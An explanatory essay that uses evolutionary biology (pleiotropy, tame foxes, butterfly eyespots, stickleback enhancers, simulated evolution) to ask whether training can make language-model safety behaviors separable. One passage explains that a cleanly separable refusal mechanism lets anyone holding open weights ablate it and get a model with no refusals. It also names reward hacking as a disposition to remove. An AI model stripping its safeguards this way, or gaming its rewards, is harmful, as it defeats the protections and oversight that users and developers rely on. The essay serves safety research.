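# Can training make safety behaviors modular and separable?

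## What it would mean for a safety behavior to be separable

A system is modular when it is divided into parts that have many links within them and few between them. Biologists use modularity to explain how a species can change one feature without spoiling the others. For example, the wings and legs of flying vertebrates share an underlying structure, but *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology* explains that evolution could shape one pair for flight and the other for walking because the two pairs can change nearly independently.

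A similar question arises about artificial neural networks. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, may refuse to help with a crime, may hold knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, and may have learned to cheat on its tasks. Developers would like to change any one of these without affecting the rest of the model. Whether they can depends on how training arranged these behaviors and this knowledge inside the network, and possibly on whether they could have trained it differently.

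### Genes, traits and the map between them

A gene is a stretch of DNA that influences how an organism develops and functions. A trait is an observable or measurable feature, such as eye color or bone length. An organism's genotype is its full set of genes, and its phenotype is its full set of traits. The genotype-phenotype map is the rule that determines which phenotype each genotype produces.

Genes and traits rarely correspond one-to-one. Many genes affect the length of a bone, and a single gene often affects several traits, which is called pleiotropy. In the disease phenylketonuria, for example, a fault in the gene for one enzyme lets an amino acid build up in the body, which harms both the nervous system and the skin. Pleiotropy is also one reason breeding for one trait can change others, an effect called a correlated response to selection.

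If every gene affected every trait, it is hard to see how anything complicated could improve, since each gain would cause damage somewhere else. *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) addresses this problem and opens with a fruit fly gene called "eyeless". By switching the gene on in the wrong tissues, experimenters made flies grow extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. These eyes were complete, with cornea, pigment and light receptors, and responded electrically to light. The change put eyes in new places while keeping the relations among their parts intact.

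Wagner and Altenberg call a map from genes to traits modular when most pleiotropic effects stay within groups of traits that serve the same function and few cross between groups. In their illustration, traits A to D serve one function and traits E to G serve another. Three genes act mainly on the first group, and three other genes act mainly on the second. A gene in a modular map can still affect four traits at once, as long as those traits belong to the same group. Modularity in this sense is a matter of degree, and they note that a full measure would have to allow for modules that overlap or sit inside one another.

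The benefit they expect is evolvability, the ability to produce useful heritable change. Some of their evidence comes from computing. In 1959 Friedberg tried to evolve computer programs by randomly altering their code, and failed because almost any alteration scrambled what the program did. Koza later succeeded by swapping whole branches of a program's tree structure. Both methods relied on variation and selection, but they represented programs differently, so a typical change had a different effect.

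Wagner and Altenberg consider one way that a map in which everything affects everything could become modular. Selection pushes one group of traits in a new direction while holding the others in place, which favors mutations that weaken the genetic ties between the two groups. The process was slow in their simulation, where the variability of the traits kept shifting for about 4,000 generations, and they did not think the evidence available at the time could settle whether it explains modularity in nature. The counterpart in machine learning is to train a model to change on one set of data while penalizing any change on another.

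Altenberg (2005), in *Modularity in Evolution*, later qualified the argument. He proposed that the advantages credited to modularity come from an alignment between the directions in which an organism can vary and the directions in which selection pushes, rather than from modularity itself. Modular maps may make that alignment easier to reach, but they do not guarantee it. Similarly, modularity in a language model helps a developer only if the divisions between parts match the edits the developer wants to make. If a model kept its French in one part and its German in another, that separation would not help a developer remove its knowledge of nerve agents, since that knowledge could sit in both parts.

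### Weights, gradients and what corresponds to what

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each unit (or "neuron") influences others. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on some data. The gradient is the slope of the loss for each weight, and it shows which way to nudge every weight to reduce the loss. Training repeats these nudges many times.

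Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. It can change all the model's weights, or freeze them and train only an adapter, a small set of added weights that developers can later remove. The most common type of adapter is called LoRA.

In the comparison with biology, a model's weights correspond to genes, its behaviors to traits, and training to selection. The relation between weights and behaviors corresponds to the genotype-phenotype map. Pleiotropy then means that one set of weights affects several behaviors. As a result, changing one behavior also changes others, which is usually called entanglement.

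The comparison is loose in one respect that matters here. A mutation is random and typically hits one spot in the genome, whereas a training step is directed and moves nearly every weight a little. For a single small step, the side effect has a simple formula. Let L_A be the loss on behavior A and L_B the loss on behavior B, and let the step change the weights by −η∇L_A, where ∇L_A is the gradient and η is a small step size. The loss on B then changes by approximately

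ΔL_B ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B).

The dot product in the brackets measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If it is zero, training on A doesn't change B. If it is positive, B improves along with A, and if it is negative, B gets worse. It can be zero either because A and B use different weights or because they use the same weights in ways that cancel out. Fine-tuning takes many steps and the gradients change along the way, so a dot product that starts at zero may not stay zero.

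A recent model of evolution has much the same geometry. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy, 2026) compares two maps from genes to a pair of traits. In the pleiotropic map, each mutation has an angle θ and shifts one trait in proportion to cos θ and the other in proportion to sin θ, so almost every mutation moves both. In the modular map, each mutation moves only one trait. Kim et al. also point out that parts with separate jobs need not have separate genes. The heart and the liver, for example, are different organs, but they are not encoded by different stretches of the genome. Similarly, the parts of a network could do different work when it runs and still be hard to retrain separately.

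### Structure, function and the Q score

Structural modularity is modularity in the wiring or weights of a network. Functional modularity is modularity in what the parts do, each part supporting its own task or behavior. The structural kind is easier to measure, and the standard score, Q, comes from Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. For a given division of a network into modules,

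Q = sum over modules of [ l/L − (d/2L)² ].

Here l is the number of links inside the module, L is the number of links in the network, and d is the sum of the degrees of the module's nodes (a node's degree is the number of links that touch it). The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the module. The second is the expected share if we rewired the network at random while keeping every node's degree the same.

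For example, two triangles joined by a single link have L = 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 links in total. In each triangle, two nodes have degree 2 and the bridge node has degree 3, so d = 7. If each triangle is a module, it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.429 − 0.25 = 0.179, so Q ≈ 0.36. Worse divisions score lower. Moving one bridge node into the other triangle's module reduces Q to about 0.12, and putting all six nodes into one module gives exactly zero. Newman and Girvan report that networks with clear communities usually score between about 0.3 and 0.7.

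Q has known faults even as a measure of wiring. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, point out that random networks can score high by chance, so a value means little unless one compares it with that of a random network of the same size. They also prove that maximizing Q can miss small modules. Their example is a ring of 30 groups, each with five fully connected nodes, and a single link from each group to the next. The correct division scores 0.876, but merging neighboring groups into pairs scores 0.888. In the simplest case, maximizing Q can miss modules with fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, where L is the number of links in the whole network. For a network with a billion links, that threshold is roughly 22,000, so the search could easily miss a small mechanism.

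Q is also hard to apply to neural networks because their weights are positive and negative numbers of all sizes. Researchers have to decide how to convert these weights into links, and two strong connections that cancel each other out will still look like a strong link.

A larger problem is that modules with few connections between them may still not have separate functions. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built small networks from two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module saw one handwritten digit. To solve the task, it had to recognize its own digit and learn only one bit from the other module, whether the two digits had the same parity (both odd or both even). This task strongly favored specialization. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were active, which determines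 the modularity score, Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)). The maximum Q is 0.5, and at Q = 0.4 only one in nine possible connections between the modules remains. Even above that level, the modules specialized only weakly, and each still carried considerable information about the other's digit. Specialization rose sharply only near the maximum. These are toy networks, but one counterexample is enough to show that a fairly high Q does not establish that modules have separate functions.

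Looking at units' activity instead of their wiring is of limited help. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped the units of simple networks by how they respond to inputs and, separately, by how they influence outputs. The two groupings agreed poorly. So the units that become active when a model processes text about chemistry may not be the ones whose removal would stop it from giving instructions for a synthesis.

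### Testing separability by intervention

A safety behavior is separable if editing one part of the model changes or removes the behavior with little effect on others. A developer can test this directly by measuring the target behavior and a broad set of others, removing or editing the part, and measuring everything again. Removing or zeroing a part is called ablation. A sensible control is to ablate a randomly chosen part of the same size, since removing any large enough part will damage something.

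The table below gives invented scores for two models that start out the same. In each model, the developers then ablate the part they believe holds hazardous knowledge of viruses. The knowledge tests are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing scores about 25.

| Measure (percent) | Both models before | Clean model after | Entangled model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous virus questions answered correctly | 70 | 26 | 27 |
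| General biology questions answered correctly | 80 | 79 | 54 |
| Programming tasks solved | 60 | 60 | 47 |
| Harmful requests refused | 95 | 95 | 72 |

The two ablations look equally successful in the top row. The other rows show that the ablated part of the entangled model also supported biology, programming and refusal, which an evaluation of the target alone would not have revealed.

Neuroscientists ask for a stricter result, the double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A and spares B, while damage to another part does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) applied this standard to networks trained on several cognitive tasks, using a score that counts both selective impairment and collateral damage. One pair of tasks was responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of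 two stimuli was stronger. In networks whose neurons had a smooth, saturating response, ablating sets of individual neurons scored 0.00 for this pair, meaning there was no dissociation. Ablating directions found in the network's activity, each a weighted combination of many neurons, scored 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles and 0.47 without that restriction.

A "part" of a model can therefore be a direction spread over all the neurons rather than a separate block of them. Saha and colleagues found a similar split between grammar and meaning in language models, but they tested that split by checking which sentences lay near each other in each set of directions. They did not measure what the model could still do after an ablation, so the evidence for language models is weaker.

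The test also misses side effects on any behavior it doesn't measure. Biologists face the same limit with mutations that look modular. *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy* describes the possibility that such mutations have many side effects that do not matter in the environment where the mutations arose. Those effects should start to matter when the organisms move to a different environment. Likewise, an edit to a language model that looks harmless on English exam questions may have damaged its Swahili or its conduct in long tasks, which the test did not cover.

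### Three targets and two aims

The part developers want to isolate may hold dangerous knowledge, a bad disposition or a safeguard, and "little effect on other behaviors" requires something different in each case.

Vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge that someone would need to make a virus more harmful, so a test of an edit that removes dangerous knowledge should check whether the model still knows closely related, legitimate material. The edit also has to remove the dangerous knowledge rather than suppress it, so it fails if a little fine-tuning brings the answers back.

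A bad disposition is a tendency to use abilities badly. One example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Training should remove the tendency but keep the ability, because a model that can spot a broken test is useful to the people who repair it. The relevant measure is how often the model cheats when it has the chance, including in situations unlike those in training.

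Refusal is the usual example of a safeguard. A developer may want to edit it because the model refuses nurses who ask about drug doses, or because the policy on some topic has changed. In the nurses' case, a good edit would get the model to answer them while still refusing people who want to poison someone.

One engineering aim is to make a hazard removable, so that a developer can delete the knowledge or disposition before release, or keep it only for vetted users. This requires confining everything hazardous to one part of the model. Gradient routing, for example, is meant to do this during training by using the label on each piece of data to determine which weights can learn from it. The other aim is to make a safeguard editable, so that the people responsible for a model can find the mechanism and correct it without retraining everything else.

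Separability can help a developer remove a hazard, but it can also help an attacker remove a safeguard, because an intervention works no matter who carries it out. If ablating one small part of a model cleanly removes refusal, anyone with a copy of the weights can do it and have a fully capable model with no refusals. Entangling the safeguard with abilities the attacker wants to keep could protect it, since removing it would damage those abilities, but this would also make legitimate corrections harder. How much this matters depends on who can access the weights. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can accept a separable refusal mechanism, at least if it does not sell outsiders the right to fine-tune the model, but a company that publishes its weights cannot rely on one.

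## Linked traits in foxes, butterflies and sticklebacks

When breeders select on one trait and others change with it, a standard equation gives how far each trait moves in one generation:

Δz = Gβ.

Here Δz lists the change in the average value of each trait, and β lists how strongly selection acts directly on each trait. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. A trait's variance measures how much heritable variation the population has in that trait. The covariance of two traits measures how much the same heritable differences shift both. Covariance usually comes from pleiotropy, but it can also come from separate genes that animals inherit together.

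Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The equation then becomes

Δz₁ = β₁ + 0.8β₂ and Δz₂ = 0.8β₁ + β₂.

If a breeder selects only on trait 1, so that β₂ = 0, trait 2 moves 0.8 times as far as trait 1. To keep trait 2 fixed, the breeder has to select against that change, with β₂ = −0.8β₁. Trait 1 then moves by β₁ − 0.64β₁ = 0.36β₁, so only 36% of its variance remains usable. Moving the traits in opposite directions is slower still. Selection of strength 1 on both traits moves each by 1.8, but reversing the selection on trait 2 reduces the movement to 0.2 each, in opposite directions.

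The same equation describes a small training step in a neural network if G contains the dot products between the gradients of different behaviors. In both settings, a strong link slows separation, but only a perfect link prevents it. The genetic G changes over time as genes become more or less common, and the gradients change too.

### Tame foxes and their ears

The best-known example of a correlated response in animals is also one of the most disputed. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms and bred from those that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into the cage. *Human Social Evolution* says he selected about the tamest 10 percent of each generation. Within ten generations he had foxes that sought out human contact. In the usual account, they also had floppy ears, turned-up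 tails, patches of white fur and two breeding cycles a year, and later developed shorter, wider faces.

Other domestic animals have some of these features, and biologists call the set the domestication syndrome. Belyaev selected only on behavior, so the changes in the foxes' bodies looked like correlated responses. One proposed mechanism, the neural crest hypothesis, involves cells that migrate through the early embryo and give rise to pigment cells, parts of the face and the adrenaline-releasing core of the adrenal glands. If selection for tameness favored gene variants that weaken these neural crest cells, calmer animals would also tend to have white patches and altered faces.

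Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) object in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that most of the traits are older than the experiment. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that fur farmers on Prince Edward Island, Canada, had bred since the 1880s. Those farmers selected for coat color, and the foxes were already unusually friendly. In 1928 a Canadian fur promoter supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry. White patches, ears that are slow to stand up and changes in the breeding season had all appeared on the Canadian farms.

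An old trait can still become more common as a correlated response, so its frequency is more informative than its age. Lord and colleagues cite figures showing white patches in 12 percent of selected foxes and 1 percent of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 percent and 1 percent. Slow-rising ears were almost equally common in the two groups, at 0.23 and 0.17 percent. Even the larger differences could be due to chance, because the foxes passed through at least three bottlenecks, in which a few animals founded a new population. In small populations, the frequency of a gene can change greatly without selection.

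One way to tell a genetic link from drift would be to check whether the tamest foxes in the selected population are also the ones with white patches. Lord and colleagues found no data on this. They also looked at seven other domesticated mammals and found no species in which the syndrome met all three of their criteria. These were that a trait should appear or spread when selection for tameness begins, be more common in the selected population, and occur with tameness in individual animals. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but calls the criteria too restrictive.

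*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* supports part of the objection. The skulls of selected and unselected farmed foxes differed less from each other than either group's did from those of wild foxes, although the samples were small. The mechanism is also disputed. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes an alternative to the neural crest hypothesis.

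The experiment shows that selection can change behavior quickly when a population already varies in it. It is weak evidence that selecting for tameness also changes ears and tails. Anyone who reports broad changes in a language model after narrow fine-tuning needs a record of which behaviors were already present and several repeated runs, both of which the fox experiment lacked.

### Eyespot size and eyespot color

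Experiments on the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* give a much clearer answer. Its wings carry a row of repeated eyespots, each with a white center, a black ring and a gold ring. When breeders select on one eyespot, the others change with it. Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, asked whether selection could still make two eyespots diverge.

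The researchers compared two characters, an eyespot's size and its color composition, which is the share of its diameter taken up by the black disc. The size experiment came first and used two eyespots on the upper side of the forewing. The color experiment used the fourth and sixth eyespots on the underside of the hindwing. In each experiment, the researchers selected some lines of butterflies for the same change in both eyespots (both larger, say) and others for opposite changes (one larger and one smaller). Each direction had two replicate lines, and unselected lines served as controls. In the color experiment, the researchers measured about 200 females in each line every generation and bred from the 40 most extreme. Selection lasted ten generations.

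Selection for the same change in both eyespots moved color composition two to three standard deviations away from the controls and size four to six. Selection for opposite changes quickly produced combinations of large and small eyespots that did not exist in the starting population. It produced no new color combinations, and some of the color lines showed no significant response. Averaged over the lines and measured per unit of selection applied, size responded about as much to opposite selection as to joint selection, while color responded only about a sixth as much.

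The genetic correlations between the two eyespots in the starting population, 0.58 for size and 0.68 for color, gave no reason to expect this difference. Allen and colleagues attribute it to how the wing develops. A small group of cells at the center of each future eyespot releases a signal that weakens as it spreads outward. Nearby cells turn black where the signal is strong and gold where it is weaker, and cells farther out keep the background color. The strength of the signal determines the size of the eyespot, and each eyespot has its own source. The thresholds at which cells switch color determine the proportions of black and gold, and these thresholds seem to be the same across a large region of the wing.

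They tested this by piercing the wings of pupae at a point where no eyespot normally forms. The damage sets off a similar response in the surrounding tissue and creates an extra eyespot. In lines selected for gold eyespots, the extra eyespot was golder than in lines selected for black ones. Selection had therefore changed the response of wing tissue that it had not targeted.

Allen and colleagues do not rule out other causes, such as past natural selection or rare variants that affected size and happened to have no equivalent for color. The estimate of 0.68 is also uncertain (standard error 0.15). If both eyespots are equally heritable, a true genetic correlation of about 0.87 would be enough to produce the weak response they measured. That would still fit their explanation, since thresholds shared across the wing would make the genetic correlation nearly perfect. The visible differences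 in color between two eyespots on the same wing would then come mostly from random variation in development, which selection cannot act on.

The link has also lasted over evolutionary time, with one exception. Brattström, Aduse-Poku and colleagues measured 1,249 males from 288 species and subspecies related to *Bicyclus* (*A release from developmental bias accelerates morphological diversification in butterfly eyespots*, 2020). In most of them, the color compositions of the two main forewing eyespots were tightly correlated, while their sizes varied freely. The exception was *Heteropsis*, a genus from Madagascar. In most of its species, the rear eyespot had a much wider yellow ring than the front one.

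To find out what had changed, Brattström and colleagues moved the signaling cells of the rear eyespot further forward on the wing in 473 pupae. The transplanted cells produced a narrow yellow ring, which became wide where the signal crossed a particular vein into the rear part of the wing. The signal was the same on both sides of the vein, but the tissue responded differently. In *Heteropsis*, the response had come to depend on the region of the wing, while its relatives use a single control across the whole wing.

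Both characters looked about equally linked before selection, and the difference appeared only when researchers tried to separate them. Similarly, if two behaviors in a language model tend to rise and fall together, a developer cannot tell from that correlation alone whether training could separate them.

### One gene with separate switches

In the three-spined stickleback, evolution has separated the effects of a single gene. Sticklebacks in the sea have hind fins with sharp spines, attached to a bony pelvis. At least 24 freshwater populations have independently lost most or all of this structure, according to *The role of gene expression in ecological speciation*. This may be because predatory insects can seize young fish by the spines. In crosses between fish with and without the structure, one region of a chromosome accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in pelvic size.

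That region contains Pitx1, a gene whose protein switches other genes on and off. The protein is essential in several tissues, so a fish that lost it would lose much more than its spines. *Meeting Report*, an account of a 2016 genetics conference, describes how David Kingsley's laboratory found that the protein has the same sequence in freshwater fish as in marine fish, but that the gene is no longer active in the freshwater fish's pelvis. These fish lack an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that switches a gene on in a particular tissue.

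Kingsley's group put the marine enhancer and a copy of Pitx1 into eggs from a population without hind fins, and the fins came back. The group also looked for the deletion in wild fish. *Primer and interviews* reports that 9 of 13 populations with reduced pelvic structures had deletions that overlapped the enhancer, and none of 21 populations with complete structures did. The other four populations may have lost their structures in a different way.

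The same change has occurred in other fish. *Whole-genome Comparisons Identify Repeated Regulatory Changes Underlying Convergent Appendage Evolution* reports independent deletions in the same enhancer in most of the species examined that have lost their pelvic fins. These deletions may recur partly because they have so few side effects. But *Fragile DNA contributes to repeated evolution* explains that the DNA around the enhancer also breaks unusually easily, so deletions there are common to begin with. Thompson, Capellini and colleagues (2018), in *A novel enhancer near the Pitx1 gene influences development and evolution*, found a second pelvic enhancer for Pitx1 on the other side of the gene.

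Separate switches, called enhancers, control where the fish uses Pitx1, so the fins and other structures that depend on the gene can change separately. *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, a review by Zhang (2023), makes the general argument that a change to a protein affects every tissue that makes it, whereas a change to an enhancer may affect only one. The review cites a study of yeast genes that helped the cell in one environment and harmed it in another. Over 80 percent of the genes tested showed signs that changes in regulation had reduced this conflict.

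Gene duplication can also separate linked functions. Many mammals have a single enzyme that digests both single-stranded and double-stranded RNA. An ancestor of a leaf-eating monkey acquired a second copy of the enzyme's gene, and that copy became better at digesting single-stranded RNA in the monkey's acidic intestine. Zhang reports nine changes in the second copy, each of which weakened its action on double-stranded RNA. With only one copy, the need to preserve the old function would have blocked those changes.

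In a neural network, the counterpart of an enhancer would be whatever determines when a shared mechanism is used. If a model used one mechanism to judge whether requests are harmful, a developer who wanted the model to answer nurses' questions about drug doses could leave that mechanism alone and change only how it affects answers about medicine. This approach would work well for correcting a safeguard. It would be less useful for removing dangerous knowledge, because cutting the knowledge's connection to one kind of request would leave the knowledge in the model. Similarly, the stickleback still has a working Pitx1 gene, and researchers restored the fins by putting the enhancer back.

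### How many traits a gene affects

Three animals cannot show how common such links are. Larger surveys disable or silence many genes, or compare natural variants, and count how many traits change. Zhang's review gives these results:

| Organism and method | Traits measured | Median number affected | Percent of traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice, natural variants | 70 skeletal traits | 6 | 8.6 |
| Mice, disabled genes | 308 traits of body and physiology | 6 | 1.9 |
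| Nematode worms, silenced genes | 44 traits of the early embryo | 4 | 9.1 |
| Yeast, deleted genes | 279 traits of cell shape | 7 | 2.5 |
| Yeast, deleted genes | Growth in 22 environments | 2 | 9.1 |

In every survey, most genes affected few traits and a few genes affected many. The links also formed clusters, with particular sets of genes affecting particular sets of traits. Zhang notes that the networks in yeast, worms and mice were dozens of standard deviations more modular than randomly rewired versions. Taken at face value, these results mean that organisms are much closer to Wagner and Altenberg's modular map than to one in which every gene affects every trait.

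But the counts depend on what the researchers could detect. *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map* (2012) analyzes models in which every gene affects every trait by varying amounts. These models can produce results similar to the experimental ones, including the apparent modularity, and the results change with the threshold for statistical significance.

For example, suppose a gene affects all 100 traits in a survey, and its effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a spread equal to the measurement error. The researchers would detect about 17 of the effects at the usual 5 percent significance level, and about 2 at a 0.1 percent level. In either case, the gene would appear to have narrow effects.

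Zhang replies that universal pleiotropy is not a scientific hypothesis, because its defenders can always blame a missing effect on too little statistical power. His objection is fair against the extreme version, but it does not make the low counts reliable. He lists the question as still open and shows that a proper test would be difficult, because in a species with an effective population of a million, natural selection could act on a 0.001 percent change in a moderately important trait, and almost no laboratory method can detect that.

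Developers who edit models have a similar problem. If a model scores around 80 percent on a test of 200 questions, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. An edit could lower a model's score by a point or two on each of fifty abilities without any of the drops being statistically significant. Reporting the size of each change and its margin of error is safer than counting how many abilities changed significantly.

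Recent work has moved toward measuring how strong the effects are and how long they last. *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* (August 2026) argues that even if every gene affects every trait, a gene's position in the network of gene interactions determines how much it affects each one, and that this "effective" pleiotropy is worth measuring. In human disease, *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (May 2026) grouped genetic signals into 20,041 clusters that each probably reflect one causal variant. A third of the clusters were linked to more than one disease, and 23 percent to more than one area of medicine.

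In *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether deleting a gene has the same side effects in different genetic backgrounds. They deleted the same 100 regulatory genes in two strains of yeast whose DNA differs by about 0.5 percent. In the first strain, a typical deletion changed the activity of 37 other genes. About 15 percent of those changes also occurred in the second strain. The shared changes were much more likely than the others to involve genes that the deleted gene regulates directly. Liu and colleagues also found that newer genetic variants affected more genes than older ones did, and suggest that natural selection gradually removes harmful side effects.

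If language models behave at all like this, a list of an edit's side effects in one model would be a poor guide to its side effects in the next version, even when its main effect carries over, so developers would have to test each version. They also could not expect ordinary training to remove the side effects unless the training data happened to penalize them.

A count of affected traits also mixes two kinds of link. In horizontal pleiotropy, a gene affects two traits by separate routes. One human gene is active in both the eye and the heart, and damage to it can cause cataracts and heart disease. In vertical pleiotropy, one effect causes the next. The sickle cell mutation deforms red blood cells, which block small vessels and starve organs of blood. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* found ample evidence of both kinds in yeast.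 The difference limits which traits a developer can separate. A model must be able to program to write malicious software, so no arrangement of its weights would let a developer remove the first ability and keep the second.

### Independence without modules

Biologists also disagree about how much pleiotropy slows adaptation. An influential model from 2000 predicted that complex organisms should adapt slowly, because each mutation disturbs more traits at once. The model assumed that a mutation's total effect stays the same however many traits it touches. Zhang reports that in yeast and in the plant *Arabidopsis* the total effect grows with the number of traits, fast enough that adaptation should be quickest at an intermediate level of pleiotropy. These estimates come from detected effects, so the doubts about detection apply to them too. *Pleiotropy increases parallel selection signatures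 during adaptation from standing genetic variation* provides more direct evidence. Among 1,775 genes whose activity appeared to have adapted to a new environment, the more pleiotropic ones changed more consistently across replicate populations, though the correlation was modest (0.26).

In 2003 the evolutionary biologist Thomas Hansen argued that modularity is not necessary for evolvability. Two traits can vary independently even if the same genes affect both, as long as the effects cancel out on average. Modularity also has a drawback, since it reduces the number of genes that can contribute variation to each trait.

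A small example with four genes, all equally variable and inherited independently, shows both points. In a modular map, two genes raise trait 1 by one unit each, and the other two raise trait 2 by one unit each. Each trait then has a variance of 2, and the covariance is zero. In a pleiotropic map, all four genes raise trait 1 by one unit each; two also raise trait 2 by one unit each, while the other two lower it by one unit each. The covariance is still 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, but each trait now has a variance of 4. By the equation at the start of this section, selection on trait 1 leaves trait 2 unchanged in both maps, but trait 1 changes twice as fast in the pleiotropic one. This advantage depends on the genes' opposite effects on trait 2 balancing out, and if the population lost its variation in one of the genes in the pleiotropic map, the covariance would no longer be zero.

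Deleting genes also affects the two maps differently. In the modular map, deleting two genes removes all the genetic influence on trait 2 without affecting trait 1. In the pleiotropic map, removing all the influence on trait 2 requires deleting all four genes, which also removes all the influence on trait 1. Hansen's kind of independence could therefore be enough for a developer who wants to adjust a safeguard by further training, but cutting out dangerous knowledge requires that it sit in parts the rest of the model can do without.

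## Simulated evolution with changing goals and connection costs

Biologists can evolve small networks on a computer and rerun the process many times, which they cannot do with butterflies or sticklebacks. A program creates a population of networks, gives each one a score, called fitness, for how well it does a task, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. Because researchers also choose what the score rewards, they can test which pressures make networks modular.

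Most of these simulations produce non-modular networks. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) explain in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually score higher. Even a population that starts with a modular solution soon loses it, because so many mutations add links between modules that at least one almost always raises fitness.

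Evolvability, the benefit that Wagner and Altenberg expected from modularity, comes too late to prevent this. Suppose a tangled network gets 98 percent of its answers right and a modular one gets 97 percent. The tangled network leaves more offspring now, even if the modular one would adapt ten times faster to a future task. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, call selection for evolvability indirect at best and say it cannot begin until a population already has enough modularity to speed up adaptation. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* lists several other explanations in which modularity is a side effect of something else, such as gene duplication.

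Training a language model has the same problem. The loss depends only on the current data, so it doesn't reward a model for being easy to edit later.

### The eight-pixel retina

Much of this research uses one small task. A network has eight inputs, which represent a retina four pixels wide and two high. The left four pixels can form 16 patterns, some of which count as an "object". The right four pixels have their own, slightly different list of objects. The network receives all 256 combinations and must output whether both sides contain an object. Its fitness is the percentage of correct answers.

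An engineer would probably build one part to check the left side, another to check the right, and a small final part to combine the two answers. If the question changed to whether either side has an object, only the final part would need to change. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) points out that dividing the task this way would help, but when the question stays fixed, evolution tends not to find this design.

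### Goals that share subproblems

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported that networks became modular when the goal kept alternating between the "and" question and the "or" question, which combine the same two subproblems differently. They called this modularly varying goals. The resulting networks had one module for each side of the retina and a small final part that changed each time the goal switched.

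They found the same effect in logic circuits. One goal was (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The other goal replaced the AND with an OR, and the goals alternated every 20 generations. In an example that Kashtan and colleagues reproduce, evolution toward the first goal alone produced a tangled circuit of ten gates. Alternating goals produced a circuit of eleven gates, with one module for each XOR and a third to combine them. The extra gate is consistent with the idea that tangled solutions are often more efficient.

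Populations with alternating goals also needed fewer generations to solve a problem than populations with a fixed goal, and the speedup was larger for harder problems. In the logic circuits, the speedup grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed with a fixed goal, so a problem that took 100 times as long with a fixed goal would have a speedup about 25 times as large.

The 2009 model explains both effects with a system simple enough to solve by hand. A matrix A turns a list of inputs v into a list of outputs Av, and the goal is to produce the outputs u. Apart from a constant, fitness is

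F = −‖Av − u‖² − ε Σ aᵢⱼ².

The first term penalizes wrong outputs. The second is a small cost on the size of the matrix elements, with ε much smaller than 1. A matrix is modular here if each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs.

One example has two inputs and two outputs. Goal 1 is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), and goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The modular solution to both goals copies each input to its own output, so the first output has weight a = 1 on the first input and weight b = 0 on the second.

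Every point on the line a + b = 1 satisfies goal 1, but the cost favors points with a smaller a² + b². That sum is 1 at the modular point (1, 0) and only ½ at (½, ½), so evolution toward goal 1 alone ends very close to (½, ½). Goal 2 requires a − b = 1, and evolution toward it alone leads to (½, −½). Each goal alone therefore favors a non-modular solution.

The two lines cross only at (1, 0). If the goals alternate quickly, evolution follows their average, and the average penalty for errors is

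½(a + b − 1)² + ½(a − b − 1)² = (a − 1)² + b².

The right-hand side penalizes b directly, although neither goal does so alone. Slower switching can also bring b to zero. In this example, a population at (½, ½) that suddenly faces goal 2 takes the steepest route to the line a − b = 1 and reaches it at (1, 0).

The model also gives the speed of evolution, if the weights change in proportion to the slope of the fitness function:

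| Goals | Where (a, b) ends up | Slowest rate of approach |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 only | About (½, ½) | 2ε |
| Goal 2 only | About (½, −½) | 2ε |
| Rapid alternation | About (1, 0) | About 2 |

With ε = 0.01, a population with a fixed goal quickly reaches the line of solutions, then moves along it slowly, at a rate of 0.02, because the solutions differ only in the small cost. With alternating goals, a point that satisfies one goal usually fails the other, so selection stays strong until the population nears the crossing point.

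By this argument, alternating between goals leads to whatever solution they share, whether or not it is modular. Kashtan and colleagues note that if several non-modular goals share a non-modular solution, evolution converges on it just as quickly. If the goals share no solution, as is typical of randomly chosen goals in larger systems, the population ends up somewhere between them and does poorly on all of them. A developer who wanted to use changing goals to separate two behaviors would have to choose goals whose only shared solution keeps the behaviors separate.

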